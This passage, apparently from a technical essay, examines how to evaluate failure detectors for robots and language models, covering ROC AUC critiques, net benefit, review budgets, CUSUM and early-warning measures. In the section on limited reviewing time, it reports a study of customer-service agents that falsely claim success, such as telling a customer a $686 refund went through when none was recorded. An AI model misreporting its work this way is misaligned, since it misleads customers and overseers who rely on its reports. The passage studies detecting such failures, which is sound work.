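They instead assumed that the threshold has nothing to do with the costs. The threshold is the score of a randomly chosen run, and all relative weightings of the two error rates are equally likely. Averaged over those weightings, the loss is half the false-positive rate plus half the share of failures missed. If the threshold is the score of a random failure, the false-positive rate averages 1 − ROC AUC, and the share missed averages 1/2, because half the failures score lower. If it is the score of a random success, the two values swap.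 Either way,

$$\text{expected loss} = \frac{1-\text{ROC AUC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}.$$

Even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/4, because a random threshold is usually poor. The rule for choosing costs and thresholds is the same for every detector, so on this reading ROC AUC is a consistent average loss after all. Flach and colleagues also showed that the H-measure is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, which weights all costs equally. They considered Hand's Beta distribution no less arbitrary than equal weights.

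The reply answers the objection that ROC AUC is inconsistent, but only under assumptions that fit few real users. It assumes the threshold is set at the score of a randomly chosen run, which makes an alarm rate of 90 to 95% as likely as one of 5 to 10%. Someone who knows that missing a failure is about as bad as 100 false alarms would choose the threshold accordingly. For that person, a higher ROC AUC still needn't mean a lower expected loss, as Hand objected. The objection doesn't affect ROC AUC as a measure of ranking, which has the same meaning for every detector.

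### Net benefit

Medical researchers often use a version of expected cost called net benefit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold probability $p_t$ of 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is 9 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. In general, $p_t/(1-p_t) = C_A/C_M$, and

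$$\text{net benefit} = \pi R - (1-\pi)F\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

Net benefit is the saving per run from the earlier formula divided by $C_M$, so it is measured in caught failures per run. If a missed failure is as bad as 10 false alarms, A's net benefit is 0.011, equivalent to catching 11 failures in 1,000 runs with no false alarms. B's net benefit at its corner is −0.012, so using B there would be worse than having no detector.

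A decision curve plots net benefit against $p_t$, alongside the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one. Vickers and colleagues stop their biopsy curve at a $p_t$ of 20% because they think requiring a higher risk of cancer before a biopsy would be unreasonable.

Net benefit also depends on whether the scores are accurate probabilities, because the doctor acts when the predicted risk reaches $p_t$. Dividing every prediction by 10 would leave ROC AUC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and would probably skip the biopsy. Users of a score that isn't a probability, such as semantic entropy, would first need labelled runs to estimate how often runs with a given score fail.

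### Limited reviewing time

So far we have treated all false alarms as equally harmful. But if a team can review only 100 runs a day, false alarms do more harm once the queue is full, because each one takes the place of a run that might have been a real failure. Singh, Shah and Vickers adapt net benefit to limits like this in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*.

If the team always reviews the same number of runs, reviewing takes the same effort with every detector, and detectors differ only in the failures they miss. The best detector is then the one with the highest recall at that share of runs, however serious a missed failure is. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that net benefit, precision and recall rank detectors the same way when the number of reviews is fixed. When the number isn't known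 in advance, they consider ROC AUC a suitable measure.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured recall this way for language-model agents that falsely report success. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through, but the database has no record of it. Because the customer believes the problem is solved, nobody may notice until later. The data came from 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. Advani used patterns in the agent's closing message to label 616 of the 1,730 failed runs as false successes. Human review of 200 failed runs confirmed 91.5% of the labels.

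The detector, a small set of decision trees that used the frequencies of words and word pairs, took about a millisecond per run. Advani compared it with language models that judged whether the agent had completed the task. The strongest judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5 when given each run without the agent's closing message.

| Share of runs reviewed | Detector: recall | Detector: precision | Judge: recall | Judge: precision |
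|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

With 10% reviewed, the detector's recall is 72% and the judge's is 13%, but this comparison exaggerates the detector's advantage. Advani tested the judges on a smaller set with roughly equal numbers of false and true successes. Prevalence equals precision times the share reviewed, divided by recall, which gives about 7% for the detector's rows and about 45% for the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find at most about 22% of the false successes with 10% reviewed. At 7%, the judge's recall would be about 16% and its precision about 11%, so the detector would still find more than four times as many false successes.

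The detector's 72% may also be too high for new tasks. Its three rows imply a ROC AUC of at least about 0.9, which is close to the 0.940 it reached when the same tasks could appear in both training and test data, but well above the 0.825 it reached on new tasks. The judge's ROC AUC was 0.640, so the detector also wins by that measure, but a manager could not have used ROC AUC to work out how many reviewers to hire. Advani found that judges tended to accept confident closing messages whether or not they were true, though newer models might be harder to mislead.

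How many runs to review still depends on how much worse it is to miss a false success than to do an extra review. If 70 of 1,000 runs are false successes, the detector's top 50 runs would contain about 36 of them, the next 50 about 15, and the next 100 only 12. Going from 100 reviews to 200 therefore takes about eight extra reviews for each extra false success found, which is worthwhile only if missing one is worse than doing eight more reviews.

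### When nobody knows the costs

The usual objection to weighing the two errors is that users seldom know how harmful each one is, and a detector's developers know even less. *Decision curve analysis revisited* acknowledges that the ratio of these harms is typically subjective and varies between doctors and between patients. Vickers and colleagues answer that nobody can act on a prediction without some idea of the ratio. A predicted 40% risk of cancer can't help anyone decide on a biopsy if nobody can say whether 40% is high or low.

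Researchers who don't choose how to weigh missed failures against false alarms still assume a weighting when they choose a metric. Plain accuracy, for example, counts the two as equally bad. Yet when Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences, they found that more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences reported accuracy.

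A rough range of costs is often enough. For detectors that output probabilities, Flores and colleagues average the loss over all values of $c$ between two limits $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\tilde{s})^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(y-\tilde{y})^2\right]\right).$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and the tilde means that values below $a$ become $a$ and values above $b$ become $b$. When $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, this is the ordinary Brier score.

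They tried it on predictions of breast cancer, where published advice on when to offer a preventive drug ranges from a 1.66% risk to a 3% risk. They had tuned one of their four models for a threshold of 2%. That model had by far the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, and its ROC AUC of 0.591 was below the best model's 0.606. But within the range that doctors use, its average loss was 18% lower than any other model's.

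Even if one detector has the better average over a range, the other may be better in part of it. For A and B, reporting the break-even ratio of 49 is simpler, since a user only has to decide whether a missed failure is worse than 49 false alarms. The break-even ratio also needs a range because it depends on prevalence. It is 99 if 1% of runs fail and 19 if 5% do.

Failures of the same robot or agent can also differ widely in how much harm they do. A false report about a $686 refund does more harm than one about a $5 refund, and a detector that misses only the less harmful failures may be more useful than one with higher recall. Evaluators can compare detectors by adding up the harm from the failures each one misses, but only if the test data includes how much harm each failure did.

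## The case for measuring how early the alarm comes

Suppose a robot has 100 steps to put a glass on a shelf, and two detectors score nine of its rollouts. Five succeed, and in the other four the robot drops the glass. On any given rollout, both detectors reach the same highest score. The highest scores for the five successes are 0.65, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The detectors differ only in when their scores rise. The table shows the four failures, with the threshold at 0.6.

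| Failed rollout | Highest score | Glass falls at step | First alarm, early detector | First alarm, late detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 70 | none | none |

Both detectors rank 19 of the 20 pairs correctly, so both have a ROC AUC of 0.95. Their average precision and their recall at any false-alarm budget are also equal, because these measures depend only on the highest scores. But the early detector gives the robot a chance to save two glasses, while the late detector reports glasses only after they break. Expected cost could reflect this difference, but only if the evaluator recorded when each alarm came and knew how much harm it could still prevent.

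### Timeliness against false alarms

Fraud researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. Fawcett and Provost (1999), in *Activity Monitoring*, treated fraud detection as one case of a general task, watching a stream of data and raising an alarm soon after behaviour changes. In a later talk with the same title, Provost (2001) gives the example of a phone customer who normally calls from New York. At 1:45 one morning, someone starts making short calls from Boston on the same account, three within six minutes and two more the next evening. An alarm after the first call could prevent the other four. A measure that scores whole accounts would give the same credit to an alarm after the fifth call, which would prevent none of them.

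In Provost's framework, the benefit of a correct alarm depends on when it comes. Provost counts false alarms per unit of time because an account that stays open for years has no fixed number of cases.

The activity-monitoring curve, often called the AMOC curve, plots the average time from onset to alarm against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. A perfect detector would be at zero on both axes. Another version plots the time saved, $T$ minus the detection time, where $T$ is the longest delay that still matters. If $T$ is 10 days and a detector catches one fraud after 2 days and another after 5 but misses a third, it saves 8, 5 and 0 days, an average of 4.3.

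Time saved can still exaggerate a detector's value if people would have noticed the problem themselves. Shen, Wong and Cooper, in *A Generalization of the AMOC Curve*, corrected for this in their work on disease outbreaks. They assume that doctors recognise the disease in each patient with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $w_i$ is the time from the alarm to the arrival of patient $i$, or 0 if the patient came first, the expected warning time with $M$ patients is

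$$(1-p)^M w_M + \sum_{i=1}^{M} p(1-p)^{i-1} w_i.$$

For example, suppose an alarm comes at hour 5 and three patients arrive at hours 10, 20 and 30. If doctors never recognise the disease, the alarm gains 25 hours. If they have a 50% chance of recognising it in each patient, the expected gain is 12.5 hours. Shen and colleagues applied the formula to a program that detects anthrax outbreaks, using simulated cases. When the program raised fewer than 0.1 false alarms per hour and doctors had more than a 5% chance of recognising each case, the expected gain was under half an hour. Similarly, a robot's alarm would be of little use to someone who was already watching the glass slip.

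Medical researchers still use the original curve. Choo, Lee and colleagues used it in *Beyond the ROC Curve* to evaluate a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis, because the ROC curve doesn't show when predictions are made.

### Quickest change detection

Statisticians study a closely related problem called quickest change detection. A process produces readings from one distribution, $f_0$, until an unknown moment, and from another, $f_1$, afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change while keeping the average time between false alarms above a chosen minimum.

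The best-known solution is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It repeats three steps for each new reading $x_t$:

1. Compute the evidence for a change, $\ln\left(f_1(x_t)/f_0(x_t)\right)$. This is positive if the reading is more likely under $f_1$ and negative if it is more likely under $f_0$.
2. Add the evidence to the running total $W$, and reset the total to zero if it would become negative.
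3. Raise an alarm if the total has reached the threshold $h$.

The first two steps amount to

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

Suppose a sensor in the robot's gripper gives readings that average 0 while the grip is firm and 1 while the glass is slipping. If the readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, the evidence simplifies to $x_t - 0.5$. In this example, the glass starts to slip at the fourth reading:

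| Reading | Value | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The alarm comes at the sixth reading with a threshold of 2 and at the seventh with a threshold of 3. Without the reset, the total would have been −1.7 when the slip began and would have reached only 1.4 by the seventh reading. The longer the grip had been firm, the later the alarm would have come.

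While the glass is slipping, the total rises by 0.5 per reading on average, so the delay is roughly $2h$ readings. The average time between false alarms grows roughly in proportion to $e^h$. Making false alarms ten times rarer means raising $h$ by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, which delays the alarm by about another 4.6 readings. CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case average delay for a given average time between false alarms if the readings are independent and the user knows both distributions. Robot failures rarely meet those conditions, because nobody knows in advance what the readings will look like in every kind of failure.

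The reset is still a useful idea for robots. Römer and colleagues compared summing a detector's scores from the start of the rollout with summing them over a short window of recent steps. The full sum could improve accuracy, but its alarms came much later, and it worked best on tasks where failed rollouts lasted much longer than successful ones. They concluded that the full sum mainly detected failures by their length. When the detector used only the latest score, alarms came slightly earlier, but most successful rollouts triggered a false alarm.

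Quickest change detection counts any alarm before the change as false, whereas robot researchers often want an alarm before the failure. The two are compatible if the change comes before the failure, as when a robot's grip loosens a moment before the glass falls. But if an evaluator marks only one moment, an alarm just before it may count as a mistake or a success, depending on the measure.

### Detection time

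Robotics papers use several measures of timeliness. The table shows them for the early and late detectors, and for a third that raises an alarm at step 0 of every rollout.

| Measure | Early detector | Late detector | Alarm at step 0 of every rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Mean detection time, caught failures only | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0 |
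| Mean detection time, misses counted as 1 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Time-weighted accuracy | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Early recall | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Area under early recall, up to a false-positive rate of 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The simplest measure is detection time, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* defines as the first step with an alarm in a failed rollout. Most papers divide this by a length so that they can compare tasks, but not all use the same length. Römer and colleagues divide by the longest time allowed for the task, and Lee and Har divide by the length of the rollout. If someone stops a failing robot at step 60 of a possible 100, an alarm at step 30 has a detection time of 0.3 by the first method and 0.5 by the second.

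Both papers average over caught failures only, which hides misses. The early detector's three alarms, at steps 20, 40 and 75, have a mean of 0.45. If it had also missed rollout 3, its mean would have improved to 0.30. SAFE avoids this by counting a miss as a detection at the end of the rollout. Under that rule, missing rollout 3 would worsen the mean from 0.59 to 0.65.

That rule doesn't help with the detector that raises an alarm at step 0 of every rollout, which has a perfect detection time with or without the rule. Real detectors can come close to doing this. PCA-KMeans, which raises an alarm when the robot model's activations are far from those in earlier successful runs, had a detection time of 0.00 on one of Römer and colleagues' real-robot tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. In one of Lee and Har's simulated test sets, the same method raised its alarms after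 3.57% of the rollout on average, with a balanced accuracy of 0.508.

Both papers put a detection time in brackets if the detector caught fewer than 40% of failures or raised false alarms on more than 60% of successes. Lee and Har also leave the bracketed times out of their averages. This excludes meaningless detection times, but it means the detectors' averages cover different test sets. PCA-KMeans's average of 71.86% comes from two of the 12 test sets, while the 55.65% for Lee and Har's own detector comes from all 12.

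### Time-weighted accuracy

Römer and colleagues introduced a measure that combines accuracy and earliness. They called it timestep-wise accuracy, and others call it time-weighted accuracy. It is balanced accuracy with one change, which is that a failure caught at detection time $d$ earns $1-d$ instead of 1. With $m$ failures,

$$\text{time-weighted accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{caught}} (1-d_i) + \text{share of successes without an alarm}\right).$$

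The early detector scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.25 on the failures it catches and 0 on the one it misses, for an average of 0.41. It raises no alarm on four of the five successes, so its time-weighted accuracy is (0.41 + 0.80)/2, or 0.61. The late detector gets 0.49, less than the 0.50 it would get by never raising an alarm or by raising one on every rollout at step 0.

Römer and colleagues' detector raises an alarm only when two scores are both high, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertain movements. A version that needed only one high score had a detection time of 0.02 but raised false alarms on 95% of successful rollouts. Its time-weighted accuracy was 0.51, compared with 0.65 for the original. Two ways of setting the original detector's threshold had the same balanced accuracy, 0.78, but different time-weighted accuracies. Calibrating step by step gave a detection time of 0.30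 and a time-weighted accuracy of 0.65, while calibrating on whole rollouts gave 0.47 and 0.62.

Time-weighted accuracy equals balanced accuracy minus $R\bar{d}/2$, where $R$ is recall and $\bar{d}$ is the mean detection time of caught failures. The penalty for lateness applies only to failures that the detector catches, so a detector can reduce it by catching fewer. This seems to have affected the results on PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block. Two detectors had the same balanced accuracy, 0.71. ACE, which measures how uncertain the planned movements are, had a detection time of 0.31 and a time-weighted accuracy of 0.56. STAC, which measures disagreement between successive plans, had a much later detection time of 0.52 but a higher time-weighted accuracy of 0.58. The formula implies that ACE caught nearly all the failures and STAC only about half. STAC scored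 higher because it raised fewer false alarms, and the measure gives full credit for a success with no alarm but only partial credit for a caught failure. A user who worried mainly about missed failures would probably prefer ACE.

A detector with good balanced accuracy can also have only modest time-weighted accuracy. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, a detector based on disagreement between two copies of a robot model had a balanced accuracy of 0.73 on real robots but a time-weighted accuracy of 0.58, not far above the 0.50 of a detector that never fires.

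*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reran Römer and colleagues' evaluation and found that time-weighted accuracy gave less credit than balanced accuracy to a "detector" that only counts steps. Time-weighted accuracy doesn't rule out every such trick, though, and it depends on the length used to divide the alarm time. On a block-stacking task, the evaluation divided by 120 steps although the longest test rollout had 100, which makes late alarms look earlier. Römer and colleagues had also chosen the detector's window and threshold type based on time-weighted accuracy on the test rollouts. When Li and colleagues chose them on one half of the rollouts and tested on the other, time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.04 on average and 0.15 on one task.

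A more basic limitation is that the measure counts time from the start of the rollout. A detector that raised an alarm exactly when each glass fell, with no false alarms, would score only 0.73 in the example. To score 1, it would have to raise an alarm at step 0 in every rollout that was going to fail, before anything had gone wrong. Counting from the start means nobody has to mark when each failure begins, but it also means an alarm at step 40 gets the same credit whether the glass fell at step 30 or falls at step 50.

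### Early recall

Podolinsky and colleagues use an early recall that counts only failures whose first alarm comes at or before the onset. This recall is 2/4 for the early detector and 0/4 for the late one.

A detector that raises an alarm at step 0 of every rollout has an early recall of 1, so early recall needs to be reported with the false-positive rate. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore report the partial area described earlier, up to a false-positive rate of 0.4, with early recall in place of recall. With a constant threshold, this changes only the score used for each failed rollout, which is now its highest score up to the onset. Each successful rollout is still scored by its highest score over the whole rollout.

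Suppose the early detector's highest scores before the glass falls are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 in the four failures. The two highest-scoring successes, at 0.65 and 0.3, each contribute one strip to the area up to 0.4. Two of the four failures score above 0.65 before the glass falls and three score above 0.3, so the area is (2/4 + 3/4)/2, or 0.63. If the late detector's scores before the fall are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, its area is (0 + 1/4)/2, or 0.13. A detector that picks rollouts at random and raises an alarm at step 0 gets 0.20.

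That last number is a useful reference for Podolinsky and colleagues' own results. The table shows the areas under the curve, in percent, on tasks the detectors weren't trained on. GR00T and π0.5 are robot models. LIBERO-X is a large set of simulated tasks, and ActProbe is a detector that uses the size and consistency of the planned movements.

| Test | Podolinsky and colleagues' detector | SAFE, recurrent | ActProbe |
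|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 26.7 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 47.4 | 51.2 | 30.1 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 22.7 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 47.0 | 41.2 | 13.9 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 13.6 |
| Real robot | 25.8 | 25.1 | not tested |

Their detector ranked first of nine methods in four of the six tests. But on the real robot, it scored only 5.8 points above the level for random alarms at step 0, and its results varied by much more than that between data splits. ActProbe fell below the random level in two tests, probably because many of its alarms came after the failure had begun.

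Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector for this measure. They labelled every step of a failed rollout up to the onset as a failure, reasoning that these steps teach a detector what leads to a failure. They left out the later steps, which they reasoned would teach it what a failure looks like. Other ways of labelling the steps gave worse early detection on LIBERO-X.

Like pooled ROC AUC, early recall can reward a detector just for giving harder tasks higher scores. Suppose a robot attempts two tasks 100 times each, failing 80 times on task A and 20 times on task B. A detector that raises an alarm at step 0 of every attempt at task A has an early recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Its area up to 0.4 is about 0.61, almost the same as the early detector's. The alarms carry information, but a list of hard tasks would give the user the same information.

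An alarm one step before the glass falls also counts as much as one 20 steps before, even if the robot needs 15 steps to put the glass down safely. Requiring a minimum lead time fixes this. The early detector's lead times in the three rollouts it catches are 20, 10 and −15 steps, so with a minimum of 15 steps its early recall would be 1/4 instead of 2/4. The right minimum depends on what the alarm triggers, since stopping an arm takes much less time than calling a person over. Li and colleagues recommend measuring lead time from when the alarm reaches the user, after all processing, rather than from the timestamp of the camera image that triggered it.

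### Scoring every timestep

*FailureSpot* instead tests whether the score is high at the right steps. The researchers ran three robot models on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, with 500 rollouts per model. They went through each rollout frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from the task, for example by missing the object or getting stuck. Every step from then on counts as failing. If the robot recovered and completed the task, they also marked the recovery, and the steps after it count as normal.

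With these labels, we can compute ROC AUC over timesteps, which is the chance that a random failing step scores higher than a random normal one. The table compares this with the usual ROC AUC over rollouts for the robot model π0 on unfamiliar tasks, with both values in percent.

| Detector | Per rollout | Per timestep |
|---|---|---|
| FailureSpot, perceptron | 81.8 | 90.5 |
| ActProbe | 69.5 | 55.4 |
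| SAFE, perceptron | 67.7 | 76.6 |
| STAC | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 63.2 | 70.0 |

ActProbe scored slightly higher than SAFE's perceptron version per rollout but more than 21 points lower per timestep. Among all nine detectors, it placed third per rollout and last per timestep. On another robot model, π0-FAST, SAFE's recurrent version and STAC were nearly tied per rollout, at 73.4 and 73.3, but scored 65.2 and 83.9 per timestep.

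FailureSpot's lead is partly due to its training, since it learned from some step-by-step labels, while SAFE and ActProbe learned only from the outcome of each rollout. But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because a plain perceptron trained on the same number of labelled rollouts scored only 61.8 per timestep. FailureSpot also learned from automatically detected signs of trouble, such as very small or inconsistent movements, and its researchers labelled the rollouts it was least certain about.

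A high ROC AUC per timestep doesn't mean that a detector warns early. A detector might give every step of a failed rollout a score of 0.9 and every step of a successful one 0.1. In the example with the glasses, it would raise an alarm at the first step of all four failures and never on a success. But the four failed rollouts include 220 normal steps before the glass falls, and these get the same score as the failing steps. If the successes last 60 steps each, they add 300 normal steps with lower scores. The ROC AUC is therefore (300 + 220/2)/520, or 0.79, per timestep, although it is 1 per rollout. Conversely, a score that simply rises with time would tend to do well per timestep, because failing steps mostly come late in a rollout.

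ActProbe's low value per timestep could therefore mean that it warns early, which the measure penalises. Podolinsky and colleagues' results make this unlikely, because ActProbe also had low early recall in their tests, though they used other robot models and mostly other tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues also tested FailureSpot, which they rebuilt from its description because its code wasn't public. Its area was between 19.6 and 26.2 on the three LIBERO-X tests, close to the level for random alarms, although it did better on LIBERO-10. The low areas make sense because FailureSpot learns that the steps before an onset are normal, while Podolinsky and colleagues' detector learns that they are failures. Early recall is the better measure for a user who wants to prevent the failure, and the per-timestep measure is better for knowing whether the robot is failing now.

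*FailureSpot* also examines earliness, by comparing the average time of the first alarm with the average onset. At the detector's most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average onset. But the average alarm can be early even when some alarms are late. In the three failures that the early detector catches, the average alarm comes at step 45 and the glass falls at step 50 on average, but one of the alarms is 15 steps late.

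### When does a failure begin?

A falling glass has a clear onset, but many failures don't. Podolinsky and colleagues define the onset as the earliest point at which the mistake that caused the failure becomes apparent. If there is no single mistake, as when a robot gets stuck, they use the time when a human operator would take over. If the robot behaves sensibly but is too slow, the onset is the end of the rollout, so any alarm counts as early. Slow runs made up less than 3% of failures in each of their data sets, but stuck robots made up 12% to 30%, and the onset in those runs depends on how long the imagined operator would wait before taking over.

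Definitions of when a failure begins also differ when the robot recovers from a mistake. Suppose a robot misses the glass at step 30, picks it up on a second try, then drops it at step 80. Podolinsky and colleagues mark the mistake responsible for the failure, which is the drop, so an alarm at step 50 is 30 steps early. *FailureSpot* marks the first clear departure from the task, which is the miss, so the same alarm is 20 steps late. If the robot hadn't dropped the glass, an alarm at step 31 would count as false when scoring whole rollouts, because the attempt succeeded, but as correct when scoring individual timesteps.

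Römer and colleagues want to detect situations from which the robot would not succeed if it carried on, which suggests a third definition of the onset. In a simulator, researchers could look for this point by restarting the robot many times from each step and finding where its success rate collapses. This would replace a judgement about video with a measurement, but it would take a lot of computation and is rarely possible with a real robot. The onset could also come well before anything looks wrong, for instance when the robot first reaches for the wrong cupboard.

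The onset labels can also be wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, watch each failed rollout, estimate the onset, and then refine the estimate to a single frame using a slowed-down clip. This cost about one cent per failed rollout, far less than paying people to go through the video frame by frame. But neither the model nor a person is likely to be accurate to a single frame, and an error of a few steps can make an early alarm count as late.

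Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing alarms with an interval that reviewers have checked, instead of a single moment. If each onset in the glass example were uncertain by 12 steps either way, the early detector's alarm in rollout 1 would be early and its alarm in rollout 3 late, wherever in that range the onset fell. Its alarm in rollout 2, at step 40, could be early or late, because the onset could be anywhere from step 38 to step 62. Its early recall would then be either 1/4 or 2/4. The late detector's early recall would still be 0, so these rough onsets would be enough to choose between the two detectors.

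## Does the detector with the best ROC AUC warn before the failure?

If the detector with the highest ROC AUC usually also gave the earliest useful alarm, researchers could choose by ROC AUC and measure timing only as a refinement. Otherwise, anyone who wants to prevent failures needs to measure timing too. The two detectors of falling glasses had equal ROC AUCs and very different alarm times, but that example was made up. Among real detectors, those with higher ROC AUCs may also give earlier alarms, since a network that recognises failures well may also recognise their first signs. The most direct test comes from De Negri and colleagues' study of language models that get stuck in repetition loops.

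### Comparing alarms with the start of a loop

De Negri and colleagues distinguish three tasks: classifying a finished response, detecting a failure that is under way, and warning of a failure before it begins. Their evaluation protocol, PREWARN, covers all three and requires a label for the onset of each failure. It has three steps:

1. On validation data, find the lowest threshold at which no more than a chosen share of healthy responses raise an alarm. The main results use 5%.
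2. Keep that threshold fixed and run the detector on the test responses.
3. Compare the alarms with the onsets.

The third step gives recall, the median lead time, and the share of caught failures whose first alarm comes before the onset. It also gives the warning coverage, the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that score above the threshold. If a loop begins at token 1,000 and 64 of the tokens from 744 to 999 score above the threshold, the coverage for that response is 25%.

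Three open models (Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) each answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. A response counted as a failure only if it was still looping when it reached the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked the test responses. On the main test set, loops made up 3.2% of Apertus's responses, 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's.

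The main detectors were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations at one layer of the model. The researchers trained them to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the loop. A "frozen" probe uses the model's activations unchanged. For an "adapted" probe, the researchers also trained small additional weights in the layers below, so it needs a second pass through those layers.

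The researchers compared the probes with a rule that ignores the text. It scores the last token 1 if the response has reached the 4,096-token limit, and scores every other token 0. All loops reach the limit, but only about 0.2% of Apertus's healthy responses do, so the rule's ROC AUC on Apertus is (1 + 1 − 0.002)/2, or 0.999. On Llama and Mistral, this length rule had the highest ROC AUC of all the detectors, even though its alarm comes only when the response is over.

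### Nearly equal ROC AUCs, different warnings

The table compares the length rule with three probes on layer 15 of Apertus, with thresholds set to give false alarms on 1% of healthy responses. The two frozen probes had the highest and lowest validation ROC AUC among the training methods that met a minimum standard for detecting loops.

| Detector | ROC AUC | Warning coverage | First alarm before the onset | Median first alarm |
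|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, highest ROC AUC | 0.9998 | 2.8% | 24% | 124 tokens after the onset |
| Adapted probe | 0.9991 | 22.0% | 43% | 41 tokens after |
| Length rule | 0.9990 | 0% | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Frozen probe, lowest ROC AUC | 0.9980 | 1.8% | 24% | 88 tokens after |

The probes with the highest and lowest ROC AUC warned equally often, and the adapted probe, which ranked between them, warned nearly twice as often. Two other detectors differed even more at the 5% budget. A rule that counts recently repeated tokens had a ROC AUC of 0.9983, and an adapted probe on a later layer had 0.9982, but 27% of the rule's first alarms came before the loop, compared with 72% of the probe's.

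De Negri and colleagues also rearranged the scores of the first probe in the table, which left its ROC AUC at 0.9998. The share of early alarms fell from 24% to 1% when they kept only the highest score in each response, and rose to 96% when they shuffled the scores within each response. But shuffling moves scores from inside the loop to tokens before it, which no working detector could do. The experiment shows how much timing could vary at the same ROC AUC, but a comparison of real probes is needed to show how much it usually varies.

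One comparison used the same kind of frozen probe on every layer of Apertus. ROC AUC was above 0.96 on every layer, but warning coverage was seven times higher on the best layer than on the worst.

Another paper compared 27 ways of training a probe. The researchers ranked the methods by ROC AUC and by warning coverage on validation data, then checked how well each ranking predicted the order of warning coverage on test data. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ranking by ROC AUC gave a tau of 0.33, which means it ordered about two-thirds of pairs correctly, compared with half for a random ranking. Ranking by warning coverage gave 0.94, or about 97% of pairs. Noise alone doesn't explain the low value for ROC AUC, because the ROC AUC rankings on validation and test data agreed with a tau of 0.79.

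However, warning coverage exaggerates how much most users would lose by choosing a probe by ROC AUC. On layer 15, the adapted probe covered 3.4 times as much of the warning window as the probe with the best ROC AUC, but the best frozen probe covered only 1.2 times as much. Much of the adapted probe's advantage came from additional high scores in responses that had already raised an alarm. At the 5% budget, adaptation raised warning coverage from 19% to 52%, but it raised the share of first alarms that were early only from 66% to 70%, so a system that stops the response at the first alarm would gain little from it. Such a system would still do worse with the frozen training method that had the best ROC AUC, since about 55% of that method's first alarms were early, compared with 66% for the other frozen method.

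### Warnings on three models

The next table shows the share of first alarms that came before the loop, with one frozen probe per model. The last column shows this share at the 5% threshold for competitive programming and medical questions, which were not in the training or validation data.

| Model | ROC AUC, main test | 5% budget | 1% budget | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.9994 | 66% | 43% | 46% |
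| Llama | 0.9986 | 59% | 18% | 20% |
| Mistral | 0.9916 | 26% | 8% | 12% |

At the 5% budget, the probes warned before most loops on Apertus and Llama, with a median first alarm 172 and 137 tokens before the onset. On Mistral, the median first alarm came 108 tokens after the onset, and even the best adapted probe gave early alarms for only 39% of the loops it caught. The Mistral probes flagged tokens just before a loop no more often than earlier tokens. De Negri and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain little or no sign of the loop until it begins. ROC AUC puts the three models in the right order, but it falls only from 0.9986 to 0.9916, while the share of early alarms falls by more than half.

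On the new prompts, ROC AUC rose to 1.0000 for Apertus and Llama, but the share of early alarms fell. Much of this fall may be due to the threshold, which was stricter than intended and produced false alarms on only about 0.3% of healthy responses to these prompts, instead of 5%. The early-alarm rates are close to those at the 1% false-alarm budget. Recalibrating the threshold on the new prompts might restore some of the lost warnings.

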